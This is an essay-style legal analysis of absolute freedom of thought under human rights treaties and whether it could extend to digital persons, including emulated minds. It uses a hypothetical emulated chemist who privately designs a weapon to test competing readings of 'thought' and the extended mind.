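# Absolute freedom of thought in human rights law and its extension to digital persons

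## The treaty rules and the idea of a digital person

Freedom of thought is the right to form, hold and change one's thoughts without interference from the state. It appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and in the main treaties that followed. More than 100 national constitutions recognise the right, according to *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report to the General Assembly from the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief.

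A state may limit most human rights if it has a law and a good enough reason. It may, for example, jail a burglar, reroute a march or ban a broadcast. Freedom of thought is the standard exception, because on the usual reading of the treaties no reason can justify limiting it. This absolute protection covers the forum internum, the inner sphere of thought, conscience and belief. The law may limit the forum externum, the outward expression or practice of thought and belief, on stated grounds. The distinction goes back to the sixteenth century, according to *The Historian's Forum Internum* (De Baets, 2023).

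This law developed with human beings in mind, who can accomplish fairly little by thinking alone. A digital person, meaning a mind that runs on computers and has the status of a person with rights, might accomplish much more. It could design, test and improve something dangerous before any outward act. Whether the absolute protection could extend to such a person depends first on what the treaties provide and whom they cover.

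### Article 18, paragraph by paragraph

The central text is Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). States negotiated the ICCPR alongside the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, and the UN General Assembly adopted both in a single resolution on 16 December 1966. By 2024, 174 countries had ratified the ICCPR, according to *ICCPR Article 18*, a BYU teaching outline.

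Article 18(1) gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion". This right includes the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of one's choice, and to manifest it, alone or with others, in public or private, through worship, observance, practice and teaching. Thought is mentioned only in the opening words, and all the detail that follows concerns religion and belief.

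Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. This ban was already in the draft article that the UN Commission on Human Rights unanimously approved in June 1952, according to JTA's *Human Rights Commission Approves Guarantee of Religious Freedom* (1952). The 1952 wording covered the freedom to "maintain or to change" a religion, while the final text has the vaguer "have or to adopt".

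The only limits are in Article 18(3), which allows a state to restrict the freedom to manifest religion or beliefs if the restriction is prescribed by law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the fundamental rights and freedoms of others. Article 18(4) obliges states to respect the liberty of parents to ensure that their children's religious and moral education fits the parents' own convictions.

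Article 19 follows the same pattern. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference. Its second grants freedom of expression, and its third allows restrictions on that freedom, including for national security.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) is the standard guide to Article 18. The Committee is a body of eighteen experts that monitors the ICCPR, and its general comments carry weight with governments and courts but do not bind them. *General comment No. 22* reads the article as covering "freedom of thoughts on all matters" and as protecting thought and conscience equally with religion. It says Article 18 "does not permit any limitations whatsoever" on thought, conscience or a person's choice of religion or belief. It also says no one can compel a person to reveal their thoughts, based on Article 18(2) and the right to privacy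 in Article 17.

The Committee also interpreted the ban on coercion broadly, to cover both threats of force or criminal penalties and indirect pressure, such as rules that cut people off from education, medical care or jobs because of what they believe. The ban protects people with non-religious beliefs equally. The Committee held that the phrase "have or to adopt" necessarily includes the right to replace one religion with another or with atheism, which restores what the 1952 draft had stated explicitly.

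The list of grounds in Article 18(3) is closed, and the Committee's general comment specifically names national security as a ground that states may not add. A government therefore cannot invoke national security even against the outward practice of a belief, though it can invoke it against expression under Article 19(3). This means a state can restrict the publication of plans for a weapon, but no clause lets it restrict someone for only thinking about the weapon.

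### Why non-derogable does not mean absolute

International law gives states two ways to cut back a right. The usual one is limitation, which applies to qualified rights. A state may restrict these if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. The other is derogation, the suspension of a right in a public emergency. Article 4 of the ICCPR permits derogation when an officially proclaimed emergency "threatens the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Article 4(2) lists the provisions that no state may suspend even then. Article 18 is on the list, along with the right to life and the bans on torture and slavery.

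Every part of Article 18 is therefore non-derogable, including the freedom to manifest a belief. But manifestation remains a qualified right. A government that closes places of worship for a month during an epidemic does not need to suspend Article 18, and Article 4(2) forbids it to. It can rely on the public health ground in Article 18(3), but the closure must meet the same test of legality and necessity that applies outside an emergency.

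Nothing can justify infringing an absolute right, whatever is at stake. Article 18 does not use the word "absolute", but freedom of thought qualifies because Article 18(3) allows limits only on manifesting a religion or belief, and Article 4(2) rules out suspension. A state therefore has no lawful way to restrict thought.

A right can also be unconditional without being expressly protected from suspension. The Committee described the right to hold opinions as unconditional, just like freedom of thought, but Article 4(2) does not list Article 19, so a state could argue from the wording alone that it may suspend the right in an emergency.

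Under Article 5(1), the ICCPR gives no one a right to engage in activity "aimed at the destruction" of other people's rights. A government might argue that this covers designing a weapon of mass killing, even in private thought. But the clause requires a destructive aim, and a person who has worked out how to do something terrible without deciding to do it has no such aim yet. Treating private thinking as an "activity" under Article 5 would also undo the separation between thought and its outward manifestation on which Article 18 rests.

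### The European and American conventions

The two main regional treaties depart from the ICCPR in ways that weaken any claim that the absolute protection of thought is universal.

Article 9 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), usually called the European Convention, opens with the same right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and it too allows limits only on manifesting religion or belief. National security is again not one of the permitted grounds for those limits, although the Convention's articles on privacy, expression and assembly all include it. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) describes the right to hold a belief as "absolute and unconditional". A state may not dictate what people believe or coerce them into changing their minds.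 The guide is a digest of case law that the Court's staff prepare, and it does not bind the judges.

Article 15(2) of the European Convention lists the provisions that states may never suspend, even in an emergency, and Article 9 is not among them. As the text is written, a European government facing a war or comparable emergency could suspend all of Article 9, including its protection of the inner sphere, to the extent the situation strictly required. That is hard to reconcile with calling the right absolute. A government would struggle to show that controlling what people think was ever strictly required, but an absolute right is supposed to hold whether or not a restriction is necessary.

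Caroline Roberts's doctoral thesis (2019) challenges the prevailing view that Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights clearly separates an absolute inner sphere from a qualified outer one. A later chapter by Roberts (2023), in *The ECtHR's General Principles Concerning ECHR Article 9*, argues that the Court intuitively grasps how closely the two spheres connect, since actions flow from the inner one. If so, restricting what people do can also burden what they think, and the boundary is less clear than the terms *forum internum* and *forum externum* suggest.

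The Organization of American States' *American Convention on Human Rights* departs further by putting conscience and religion in Article 12 and thought in Article 13, where it shares a single right with expression. Article 13(2) prohibits prior censorship but allows later liability on several grounds, including national security and public order. Because that paragraph applies to the whole combined right, Shaheed concludes that freedom of thought is ostensibly not absolute under the American Convention. Article 27(2) supports the same conclusion, since it protects Article 12 from suspension in an emergency but not Article 13.

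This scheme would protect a weapon design less than a religious belief. Article 12(2) still forbids restrictions that might impair the freedom to maintain or change one's religion or beliefs. A set of technical ideas is hardly a belief in that sense, so its protection would have to come from Article 13. That article may have been intended to cover only spoken and written thought, since the rest of it describes only communication, but the text does not settle the question.

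### Why the drafters named thought separately

The records of the Universal Declaration partly explain why it protects thought as well as religion and conscience. Charles Malik, the Lebanese delegate, regarded the free use of the mind as essential to protecting "the human person's most sacred and inviolable possessions". René Cassin of France called freedom of thought "the origin of all other rights" at a meeting of the UN Commission on Human Rights. The commission's *Summary Record of the Sixtieth Meeting* (1948) places that meeting at Lake Success, New York, on 4 June 1948. Shaheed, who quotes both remarks, reports that the drafters deliberately put thought first in the article. Several delegates wanted the word to cover political, scientific and philosophical thinking because they had in mind the persecution of freethinkers, scientists and dissidents.

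The drafters therefore intended to protect scientific thought as well, which makes it harder to argue that Article 18 was only about faith and conscience.

The Soviet delegate, Pavlov, proposed an amendment to the draft Declaration with the words "Everyone must be guaranteed freedom of thought". The United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Meeting* (1948) records that delegates rejected these words by 23 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, on 9 November 1948. They rejected only Pavlov's wording, and freedom of thought remained in the final article. *‘The Mind and Conscience Are the Person’s Most Sacred Possessions’* (2025), a chapter that reviews the drafting records of both the Declaration and the ICCPR, finds only a few pertinent remarks on the right and several questions that the drafters left unresolved. One is the meaning of "thought", which international law has never defined and scholars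 still dispute.

Courts have not filled the gap. Shaheed found that, with one possible exception, the Human Rights Committee had never examined freedom of thought in deciding a complaint. Twice it decided that it did not need to, because it had already found a breach of freedom of expression. The European Court has also tended to avoid addressing the right. Shaheed's report proposes four elements for it, covering the disclosure, punishment and alteration of thoughts and the conditions in which people can think. The rule against limiting thought is about as firm as any in treaty law, but almost nobody has tested it on a hard case.

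### Who holds the right

A digital person could come about in at least two ways. One is brain emulation, in which software reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think as that person did. Another is an AI that is not copied from a human brain. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest "very tentatively" that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious and that some AIs built quite differently from brains could be conscious too. Others reject the idea that computation can produce experience. Whether any actual system is a person is a separate question from what the law would owe it if it were.

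Present law is written with human beings in mind. Article 18 of the ICCPR protects "everyone", and Article 2 obliges each state to secure the treaty's rights to "all individuals within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". Neither phrase mentions biology, but the preamble in effect does, since it derives the rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person" and refers to "all members of the human family". Article 6 grants the right to life to "every human being", whereas Article 18 uses "everyone". A lawyer for a digital person could argue from this difference that Article 18 is not limited to humans, but the argument would probably be weak, because nothing suggests that the drafters of the 1966 treaty meant to allow for nonhuman minds.

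Article 16 gives everyone the right to recognition "as a person before the law", and Article 2 bars discrimination on grounds that end with the open phrase "birth or other status", which might well cover running on silicon. But both provisions protect those who already count as "everyone" or as "individuals", so neither can establish that a digital person is one of them.

The American Convention removes the ambiguity by defining "person" in Article 1(2) as every human being. An AI with no human past could not meet that definition without an amendment. An emulated human might claim to meet it, on the ground that the same human being continues in a new medium. Bostrom and Shulman think emulation can amount to survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does, which would support that claim. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a human being can exist without a human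 body.

European law already lets some non-human entities invoke Article 9. A church, for example, may complain on behalf of its members. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, a legal entity can claim to be the victim of a violation of its freedom of thought and religion, but it cannot exercise freedom of conscience, a point that dates from a 1988 decision. The former European Commission of Human Rights refused to let profit-making companies rely on Article 9 in 1979 and again in 1996, although the guide describes the law on profit-making activity as not completely clear. These decisions show that an entity can have legal personality without a human body, but they are a poor model for a digital person, because a church has a claim through the minds of its members, while a digital person would be seeking protection for its own mind.

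### The case for extension

If the present wording does not settle the matter, the argument has to come from ethics. Bostrom and Shulman offer two principles about moral status, meaning whether and how much a being matters for its own sake. Under their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. Under their Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, the same is true if they differ only in how they came into existence.

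A faithful emulation of a human being functions as that person does and has the same kind of experience, but it runs on chips instead of cells and was copied instead of born. Under the two principles, neither difference affects moral status. So if a human being is owed an inviolable inner sphere because of their moral status, the emulation is owed one too, and a state that protected the person's thoughts but searched the emulation's would be discriminating on the basis of hardware.

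Bostrom and Shulman qualify the principles. They note that on some theories a being's status depends partly on its relationships, so a pet matters more if a family loves it. On other theories, status depends on what the being could easily have been. They also stress that equal status does not require equal treatment in every respect. For instance, digital minds are far easier to copy than biological ones, which may justify different rules on reproduction.

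The phrase "same functionality" causes most of the difficulty in applying the principles to freedom of thought. An emulation that thinks at human speed, with human memory and human lapses of attention, has the same functionality as a person, so the principles give a strong reason to protect it. A government would be more worried by an emulation that thinks a thousand times faster, forgets nothing and can accurately simulate a chemical reaction in its head. That emulation does not have the same functionality, and the principles do not establish what it is owed.

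Bostrom and Shulman address that kind of mind in another proposition, which says that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech and freedom of reproduction, requires adaptation for AIs whose abilities in those areas are superhuman. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the free speech of billionaires and corporations because money gives them such reach. The comparison works well for speech because all three treaties make it a qualified right, so campaign finance law only adjusts an existing limit. The ICCPR sets no limit on freedom of thought. Adapting that freedom would introduce the first limit, and the right would no longer be absolute for the minds concerned.

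They also suggest that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harm that happens entirely within an AI's private thought. They worry that an AI might create conscious beings inside its own mind and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". In that case the victims already exist and are suffering inside the AI's thought, so intruding on its mind to protect them is much easier to justify than intruding to protect people outside it whom the AI has not harmed and may never harm.

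### The emulated chemist

Imagine a chemist who now lives as a digital person, an emulation of her brain. In private thought, she designs a weapon that could kill a great many people and corrects the design's flaws until it would work. She has told no one and has not decided whether to use it.

A human chemist could begin the same design in her head, but she would soon need notes, reference works, equipment, materials and probably colleagues. Each of these leaves a trace in the outer sphere, where the law can prohibit, license or investigate. The practical limits of the human brain are a large part of why absolute freedom of thought has been safe. The emulated chemist may need none of these things until the design is finished, so the law could intervene only when she sends it to someone or starts having it made.

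A state could also do things to her that it could not do to a human colleague, at least not with similar precision. It could inspect her by reading her internal states, without relying on what she chooses to say. It could edit her by changing her beliefs, values, memories or skills directly, without persuasion, perhaps by deleting the design and the knowledge that led to it.

Suppose that the ICCPR covers her, because "everyone" includes digital persons. Her scientific thinking then falls within the "all matters" that the Human Rights Committee had in view. She manifests no religion or belief, so Article 18(3) offers no ground for a restriction. She expresses nothing, so the national security clause in Article 19(3) does not apply. Even if the government declares an emergency, Article 4(2) prevents it from suspending Article 18. No one may compel her to reveal her thoughts. The state can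 regulate everything around her, including laboratories and the channels through which she might send a message, but it may not restrict her thinking. To do so without breaching the treaty, it would have to persuade a court that working out a weapon in one's head is not "thought" under Article 18.

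## What counts as "thought"

The ICCPR does not define "thought", and scientists have not agreed on a definition, so a court deciding whether the emulated chemist's weapon design is thought would have no settled definition to apply. Shaheed found that neuroscientists, psychologists and linguists define the word differently, often within the same field. The legal scholar Nita Farahany reserves it for mental products with rich or substantive content, which excludes emotions and preferences. Others regard emotion as an integral part of thinking.

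In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) argue that lawyers should not wait for scientists to agree on what thought is. Each science builds its concept of thought for its own purposes, which may have nothing to do with the law's. Lawyers already set their own meanings for mental terms such as "intent" and "recklessness", and for treaty terms such as "torture" and "fair trial".

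The definition of "thought" matters more than it would for most rights, because freedom of thought is absolute. If freedom of expression is defined too broadly, a court can still uphold a restriction by weighing the speaker's interest against other people's. A court cannot weigh interests this way under an absolute right, so it can avoid absurd results only by defining "thought" narrowly or setting a high threshold for infringement.

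### The broad reading and the moderate reading

Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar at the University of Hamburg, interprets "thought" broadly in *Freedom of Thought as an International Human Right* (2021). On his reading, it covers both thoughts, as mental states, and the activity of thinking, including imaginative, artistic and irrational thinking. It also covers stored beliefs that a person could recall but is not currently considering, and the mental capacities that make thinking possible. Bublitz excludes emotions because including them would create a separate "freedom of emotion", but tampering with someone's emotions could still matter if it disturbed their thinking. He would count only serious interference as an infringement, so that such a broad right does not forbid too much.

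In *What is thought, or what should it be?* (2025), Sjors Ligthart of Utrecht and Tilburg universities defends what he calls the moderate view, that the right primarily covers thoughts with a major impact on how a person lives, such as views on politics, philosophy and science. It would generally not cover a decision about which socks to wear or a preference for tea over coffee. The right to privacy would still protect such thoughts from the state, but privacy is a qualified right.

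Some scholars define "thought" even more narrowly. Karl Josef Partsch, in a 1981 commentary, limited it to political and social thought. Malcolm Evans equated thought with conscience and warned that a broad reading could turn ordinary advertising into a violation that no state could justify. The ICCPR's drafters had a similar worry and agreed that the article should not cover ordinary persuasion.

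Bublitz and Ligthart agree on more than their labels suggest. Both accept that in practice the law confines freedom of thought to important philosophical or similar beliefs. Both also accept that courts may need to interpret an absolute right narrowly if they are ever to use it, but they disagree about where to narrow it.

### Belief, conscience and opinion

Part of the difficulty comes from the words around "thought" in the treaties. In everyday speech, to believe something is to take it to be true. In Article 18 "belief" has a narrower sense, close to "conviction", and covers commitments such as atheism, feminism or socialism. The sense is narrower because a person who manifests a belief may gain an exemption from rules that bind everyone else, as a conscientious objector to military service does. If any passing belief could earn an exemption, laws could no longer apply generally.

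But every belief is also a thought. If Article 18 covers thoughts "on all matters" but beliefs only when they are serious, it seems to both protect and exclude the same mental state. Bublitz considers three ways to resolve this. One is to protect all thoughts except minor beliefs, which would be odd, since beliefs are among the most important thoughts people have. Another is to limit "thought" to conviction, which would make it largely redundant with "conscience". Bublitz prefers to interpret "belief" broadly while it stays in the mind and narrowly once someone acts on it. On that approach, the state may not interfere with a trivial belief, but holding one does not exempt anyone from the law.

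Conscience is the moral part of this inner life. Partsch limited it to moral attitudes and beliefs. People often experience its demands as binding. The emulated chemist's conviction that she must never build the weapon would belong to conscience, but her knowledge of how to build it would not.

The ICCPR protects opinion separately, in Article 19. The drafters said only that thought and opinion were close in meaning and complementary, but not identical. A commentary that Shaheed quotes treats thought as a process and opinion as its result. Ligthart and colleagues note that "opinion" usually means a value judgement, and they think the exact boundary hardly matters because the Human Rights Committee protects both equally. It could matter in an emergency, however, since Article 4(2) expressly protects Article 18 from suspension but not Article 19. Bublitz places desires under opinion. If he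 is right, the treaty's text protects the chemist's knowledge more firmly than any wish she has to use it.

### The drafting records and "all matters"

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters begin with a treaty's ordinary meaning. They may consult the drafting records to confirm that meaning, or to determine it when the ordinary meaning is obscure or leads to an absurd result. The word "thought" is vague enough to justify consulting them.

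Ligthart defends the moderate reading partly by noting that the Universal Declaration's drafters wanted to protect political, scientific and philosophical thought. Bublitz replies that nobody has shown that the delegates meant these examples to be exhaustive. The delegates also spoke of the "inner man", which sounds broader, and they were working under time pressure and left the details to later interpreters. Ligthart concedes that the list is not exhaustive and says only that it gives some direction. This is a large concession, because the moderate reading needs evidence of what the right excludes, and the records establish only the minimum it must cover.

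The drafting history of the European Convention points more strongly to a broad meaning of "thought". The first draft of what became Article 9 mentioned only religious belief, practice and teaching. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, a French politician, proposed copying the Declaration's wording instead. According to *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention* (Benziger, 2024), he wanted to protect people from forced confessions and from police methods that rob a suspect of "control of his intellectual faculties". Interrogators who use such methods are often looking for names, places and dates, which a right covering only the suspect's philosophy of life would do little to protect.

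The Human Rights Committee's phrase "on all matters", from General Comment No. 22, appears to support Bublitz's broad reading of "thought". But when the Committee was drafting the comment, its discussion referred to "personal and collective convictions" in the political, economic, social, scientific and intellectual spheres. The phrase could therefore mean that a thought may be about anything, while leaving open how weighty it has to be. The broad reading is still more natural, because the Committee wrote "thought" in the final text when it could easily have written "conviction".

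### The European Court's test of cogency

Ligthart's best evidence comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court, including its Grand Chamber, has repeatedly held that freedom of thought, conscience and religion covers only views that reach "a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". On its face, this standard excludes trivial thoughts, such as those about socks or tea.

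Bublitz objects that most if not all of these cases concerned outward conduct. Judges had reason to be strict because the people who brought them wanted to do something the law otherwise forbade or restricted. That reason does not apply to a thought that stays in someone's head.

Ligthart has two answers. First, Article 9 includes a right to manifest religion and belief but not thought, whose manifestation falls under freedom of expression in Article 10. When the Court refers to freedom of thought under Article 9, it can therefore only mean inner thought. Second, the Court used the opening phrase of Article 9, which lawyers generally take to describe the inner sphere. If the judges had meant to limit only outward conduct, they would have referred to the freedom to manifest one's religion or beliefs.

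This argument is stronger on the Court's wording than on what the Court has decided. Ligthart acknowledges that the judges have given hardly any guidance on the four requirements and have never applied them to a case about inner thought. The formula goes back to *Campbell and Cosans v United Kingdom* (1982), where the Court used it to define "convictions", a word it called akin to "beliefs" in Article 9. Later judgments, including *Eweida v United Kingdom* (2013), apply it to freedom of thought, conscience and religion as a whole. The Court may have extended a formula about belief to the whole right without considering its effect on thought. Benziger goes further and finds it "unthinkable" to set such requirements for thought, because religion, belief and opinion all develop from it. A person has to have many half-formed views before reaching a serious and coherent one.

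A later case partly supports Ligthart. In *Vavřička v Czech Republic* (2021), a dispute over compulsory childhood vaccination, three applicants relied on Article 9 for their critical view of vaccines. The Court remarked on its own initiative that their freedom of thought and conscience might be at stake, since their stance was not religious. It then held that the complaint fell outside Article 9 because the applicants had not sufficiently substantiated it. So a person may have to show something about a thought before Article 9 applies. But these applicants wanted to be exempt from a legal duty, and Bublitz accepts a strict test in such cases.

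Ligthart also distinguishes what the law is from what it should be, and accepts that there could be good reasons to protect inner thought more broadly than outward conduct. The Court's formula interprets the European Convention and does not bind the Human Rights Committee. A digital person in a country that has ratified the ICCPR but not the Convention could rely on the phrase "all matters" without having to overcome the Court's formula.

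### A vote and a forename

Two European decisions come closer to naming a particular mental state as a thought. In a 2007 case brought by a Russian political party, the Court described an intention to vote for a specific party as "essentially a thought confined to the forum internum". This fits either reading, because voting is political, but it shows that an intention can be a thought, which matters for anyone considering whether to use a weapon.

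*Salonen v Finland* (1997) fits the moderate reading less well. Finnish parents complained that the authorities had refused to register their chosen forename for their child. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Court, accepted that their wish was a thought, given "the comprehensiveness of the concept". But it rejected their complaint, holding that registering a name does not manifest a belief and noting that nothing stopped them from calling the child whatever they liked.

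Benziger found no later decision that supports *Salonen*. Bublitz cited it in 2021 as favouring a wide understanding of thought, but in the later chapter that Ligthart answers, he gives it as an example of an interpretation that seems too broad. A defender of the moderate reading could add that naming a child matters much more to most parents than choosing socks. *Salonen* is only weak evidence for breadth, because it is a single decision and the complaint failed.

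### A threshold for infringement

The evidence does not clearly favour a narrow meaning of "thought", so Bublitz's alternative is worth considering. All of a person's thoughts would fall within the right, but only interferences of some intensity or gravity would infringe it. Judges would consider the importance of the thought's content, the kind of interference and how intrusive the means were. A trivial thought would have less protection, but still some, and a very intrusive method could infringe the right whatever thoughts it revealed.

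Ligthart thinks this may be a suitable approach and finds a model for it in Article 3 of the European Convention, the absolute ban on torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. Ill-treatment falls under Article 3 only if it reaches a minimum level of severity. Milder treatment may still interfere with the right to private life under Article 8, but the state can try to justify that interference. The Article 3 threshold depends on the circumstances, including the treatment's physical and mental effects, how officials carried it out, the victim's age, sex and health, and the setting, such as an atmosphere of heightened tension.

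In earlier work, Ligthart and Van de Pol adapted these factors to thought. They suggested considering an interference's mental impact, the methods that produce it, the victim's vulnerability, and the context. Ligthart describes these suggestions as exploratory.

A broad reading of "thought" needs some limit on what counts as an infringement. Courts oblige witnesses to report what they remember. If memories are thoughts and every compelled disclosure is an infringement, an ordinary witness summons violates an absolute right. Compulsory schooling and forced psychiatric treatment raise similar problems. In a lecture summarised in Nasseri's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human*, Bublitz argued that a duty to testify may require a person to remember but does not necessarily interfere directly with the inner domain of thought.

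One weakness of the threshold is that a digital person might not feel an inspection. The state could copy the chemist's internal states and read them elsewhere without her noticing. The mental impact would be close to zero, even though the search would be more thorough than any ever carried out on a human being. A court would find no infringement if it cared mainly about impact, but a grave one if it cared mainly about how intrusive the means were. The proposals include both considerations but do not rank them.

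The other weak point is context, because a government would argue that this includes the risk of mass killing that led it to read her mind. If judges agreed, they would be weighing public safety against her freedom of thought before deciding whether she had been wronged. The right would still be absolute in name, but it would work much like a qualified one. To prevent this, courts would have to restrict context to what makes the interference worse or milder for the person subjected to it.

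In *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought*, Ligthart (2025) also explores a more direct route, proposing a small number of implied limitations on some elements of the right, as long as they do not impair its essence. This would at least be open, since a state would have to admit that it was limiting freedom of thought. Bublitz would resist it. He argued in his lecture that the drafters agreed the right was absolute but left its scope unsettled, so interpreters should keep it absolute and work on defining its scope.

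### What the emulated chemist does to the case for breadth

Bublitz reads thought widely, although courts read belief narrowly. He justifies the difference mainly by arguing that inner thoughts do not hurt other people. In 2021 he wrote that privileging them causes no "direct setbacks to others". In the later chapter he made the stronger claim that mental events that people do not manifest "generally lack the potential to adversely affect others", at least in ways that matter to the law.

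That is a fair description of human beings, but the emulated chemist could, with one message, give a finished design to someone able to build it. Her unexpressed thinking has great potential to affect others, so the stronger claim does not hold for her. The weaker claim holds only because of the word "direct", since a design that nobody has received has not yet harmed anyone.

Bublitz could defend the claim by pointing to the word "generally". A human who could perfect a weapon without pen or paper would be an exception, and lawyers do not usually rewrite a right for one exception. But this defence fails if many digital persons can routinely do the same.

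The ordinary meaning of "thought", the phrase "all matters" and Teitgen's fear of police methods also support the broad reading, and none of them depends on thoughts being harmless. But the chemist example shows that a broad right could put other people at risk, so anyone who wants it to cover her design has to argue that protecting the design is worth that risk.

The moderate reading sorts thoughts by their importance to the person who has them. This is a reasonable way to identify what people most need protected, but it does not separate safe thoughts from dangerous ones. It excludes a harmless preference for tea and protects political doctrines that have inspired massacres.

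### Five things a mind might hold

The two readings differ on which contents of the chemist's mind the right covers. The table shows only whether each item is covered. On the broad reading, a court would still have to ask whether the interference was serious enough to infringe the right.

| Mental content | Broad reading | Moderate reading |
|---|---|---|
| A political conviction | Inside | Inside, as a central case |
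| A scientific theory | Inside | Inside if it shapes her outlook, doubtful if it is narrowly technical |
| A weapon design | Inside | Probably outside |
| A wish to use the weapon | Inside the inner sphere, but as opinion under Article 19 | Outside, unless it belongs to a wider conviction |
| A memory of where something is kept | Inside, as a stored belief | Outside |

Scientific theories are harder to classify than they seem. The drafters plainly wanted to protect scientists, and a belief in evolution can change how someone sees the world. But most scientific thought is more like a hypothesis about why a certain compound breaks down in damp air, which doesn't change how anyone lives. A right that protected only the grand theories would fit poorly with what the drafters intended.

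The weapon design raises the opposite problem. It easily passes the European Court's test if the test is read literally, because a design that would work is cogent, coherent, serious and important. It falls outside the moderate reading only because it is more know-how than a "view" and need not affect how the chemist lives. Its offensiveness alone would not exclude it, since one member of the Human Rights Committee has said that freedom of thought extends to thoughts the authorities consider offensive or illegitimate. The design also shares most of its propositions with her theory, such as which compounds are stable and how they spread. An inspector looking for the unprotected design would therefore have to read through the protected science to find it.

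The moderate reading has the uncomfortable result that a fanatic's wish to use the weapon would be safer from the state than an idle temptation. If the chemist is merely tempted to see whether the weapon would work, her wish has no major effect on how she lives and falls outside the right. If she wants to use it because she has come to believe that humanity ought to end, her wish is part of a philosophy and has a much better claim to protection. The broad reading avoids this result by protecting both wishes, and it has some support from *Salonen*, where the thought in question was a wish.

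The memory is the most ordinary of the five, and may be the one that investigators want most. Suppose the chemist remembers where she once stored a dangerous ingredient. If she had written the address in a notebook, the police could get a warrant for the notebook, although some scholars would now count it as part of her thinking. On the moderate reading, the right to privacy gives the address in her head only qualified protection, so the state could try to justify reading it. On the broad reading, the address is a thought, and her protection depends on whether taking a single fact from her mind, perhaps without her noticing, is serious enough to infringe the right to freedom of thought.

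## Where one digital person's mind begins and ends

Whether the state may read an address the chemist has stored depends partly on where her mind ends. Shaheed describes the inner sphere as a person's "inner sanctum", and lawyers usually picture it as whatever lies inside one head, which works tolerably well for human beings. But a digital person might store memories on several servers, do part of her reasoning in programs she starts and stops, and copy herself to work on two problems at once. A court would have to decide which of these memories, programs and copies are part of her mind before it could keep the state out.

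### The extended mind

Philosophers questioned whether the mind ends at the skull for reasons unrelated to digital persons. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can take place partly outside the body. Their central claim, the parity principle, is that something in the world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened in the head.

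Clark and Chalmers use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that players take about 1,000 milliseconds to imagine a shape turned by 90 degrees, but about 300 to turn it on the screen by choosing and pressing a button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shape, it would seem natural to count that as part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

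Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns belief. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

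Clark and Chalmers count only some of the information a person can look up as part of that person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, but Clark and Chalmers doubt this is essential, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

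The parity principle requires us to treat similar things alike, but someone who is sure that a notebook is not part of a mind could use it to conclude that a notebook-like store inside the head is not either. This weakness matters less for Otto than for digital persons, because human heads contain nothing much like a notebook. A digital person could keep thousands of plain text files on the same chips that run her emotions, and the principle alone does not establish whether all of them are part of her mind or none are.

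### Diaries, searches and phones

Many of the people Shaheed consulted for his 2021 UN report suggested that diaries, notebooks, search histories and the contents of phones might be thought itself, not merely an expression of it. Shaheed left the question open, but observed that absolute protection for some forms of expression would cause complications, including in the justice system, and that the right to privacy already gives these items qualified protection. If a diary counted as thought, for example, no judge could order its seizure, even in a murder case. German courts have faced a version of this problem with diaries and with people talking to themselves.

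O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, wanted Shaheed to go further. They criticise his report for a "Cartesian" picture in which information enters the mind, thought happens inside, and behaviour comes out. They argue that thought outside the head poses a crucial problem for the legal distinction between manifested and unmanifested thought, and that forcibly searching someone's phone could violate freedom of thought.

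Clark and Chalmers had expected the internet to fail their conditions for most people. In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), the psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones replies that much of the population now consults a search engine whenever a question arises, can always reach one by phone, and accepts what trusted sources report. He concludes that internet searches have become thought and that they, like diaries and notebooks, deserve absolute protection rather than only the protection of qualified rights such as privacy.

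McCarthy-Jones also cites a study by Marthews and Tucker of searches before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the scale of internet surveillance. Searches for terms that might get a user into trouble with the government fell by 10%. This is good evidence that surveillance changes what people are willing to look into. But that effect would be just as worrying if searching were only an aid to thought, so the study supports strong protection for searches without showing that they belong to the inner sphere.

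A later chapter, *What Is Thought and What Makes It Free?* (McCarthy-Jones and Walmsley, 2025), narrows the claim by proposing absolute protection for extended thought, such as diary use and some internet searches, only when a person uses it for self-government. This would exclude many files from absolute protection. But an official would often have to read a file to learn what its owner was using it for, and reading it would defeat the protection.

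### Damage to a device as assault

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos start from the premise that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault. If the extended mind is real and a device can be such a part, then intentionally compromising the device can be assault, not just damage to property.

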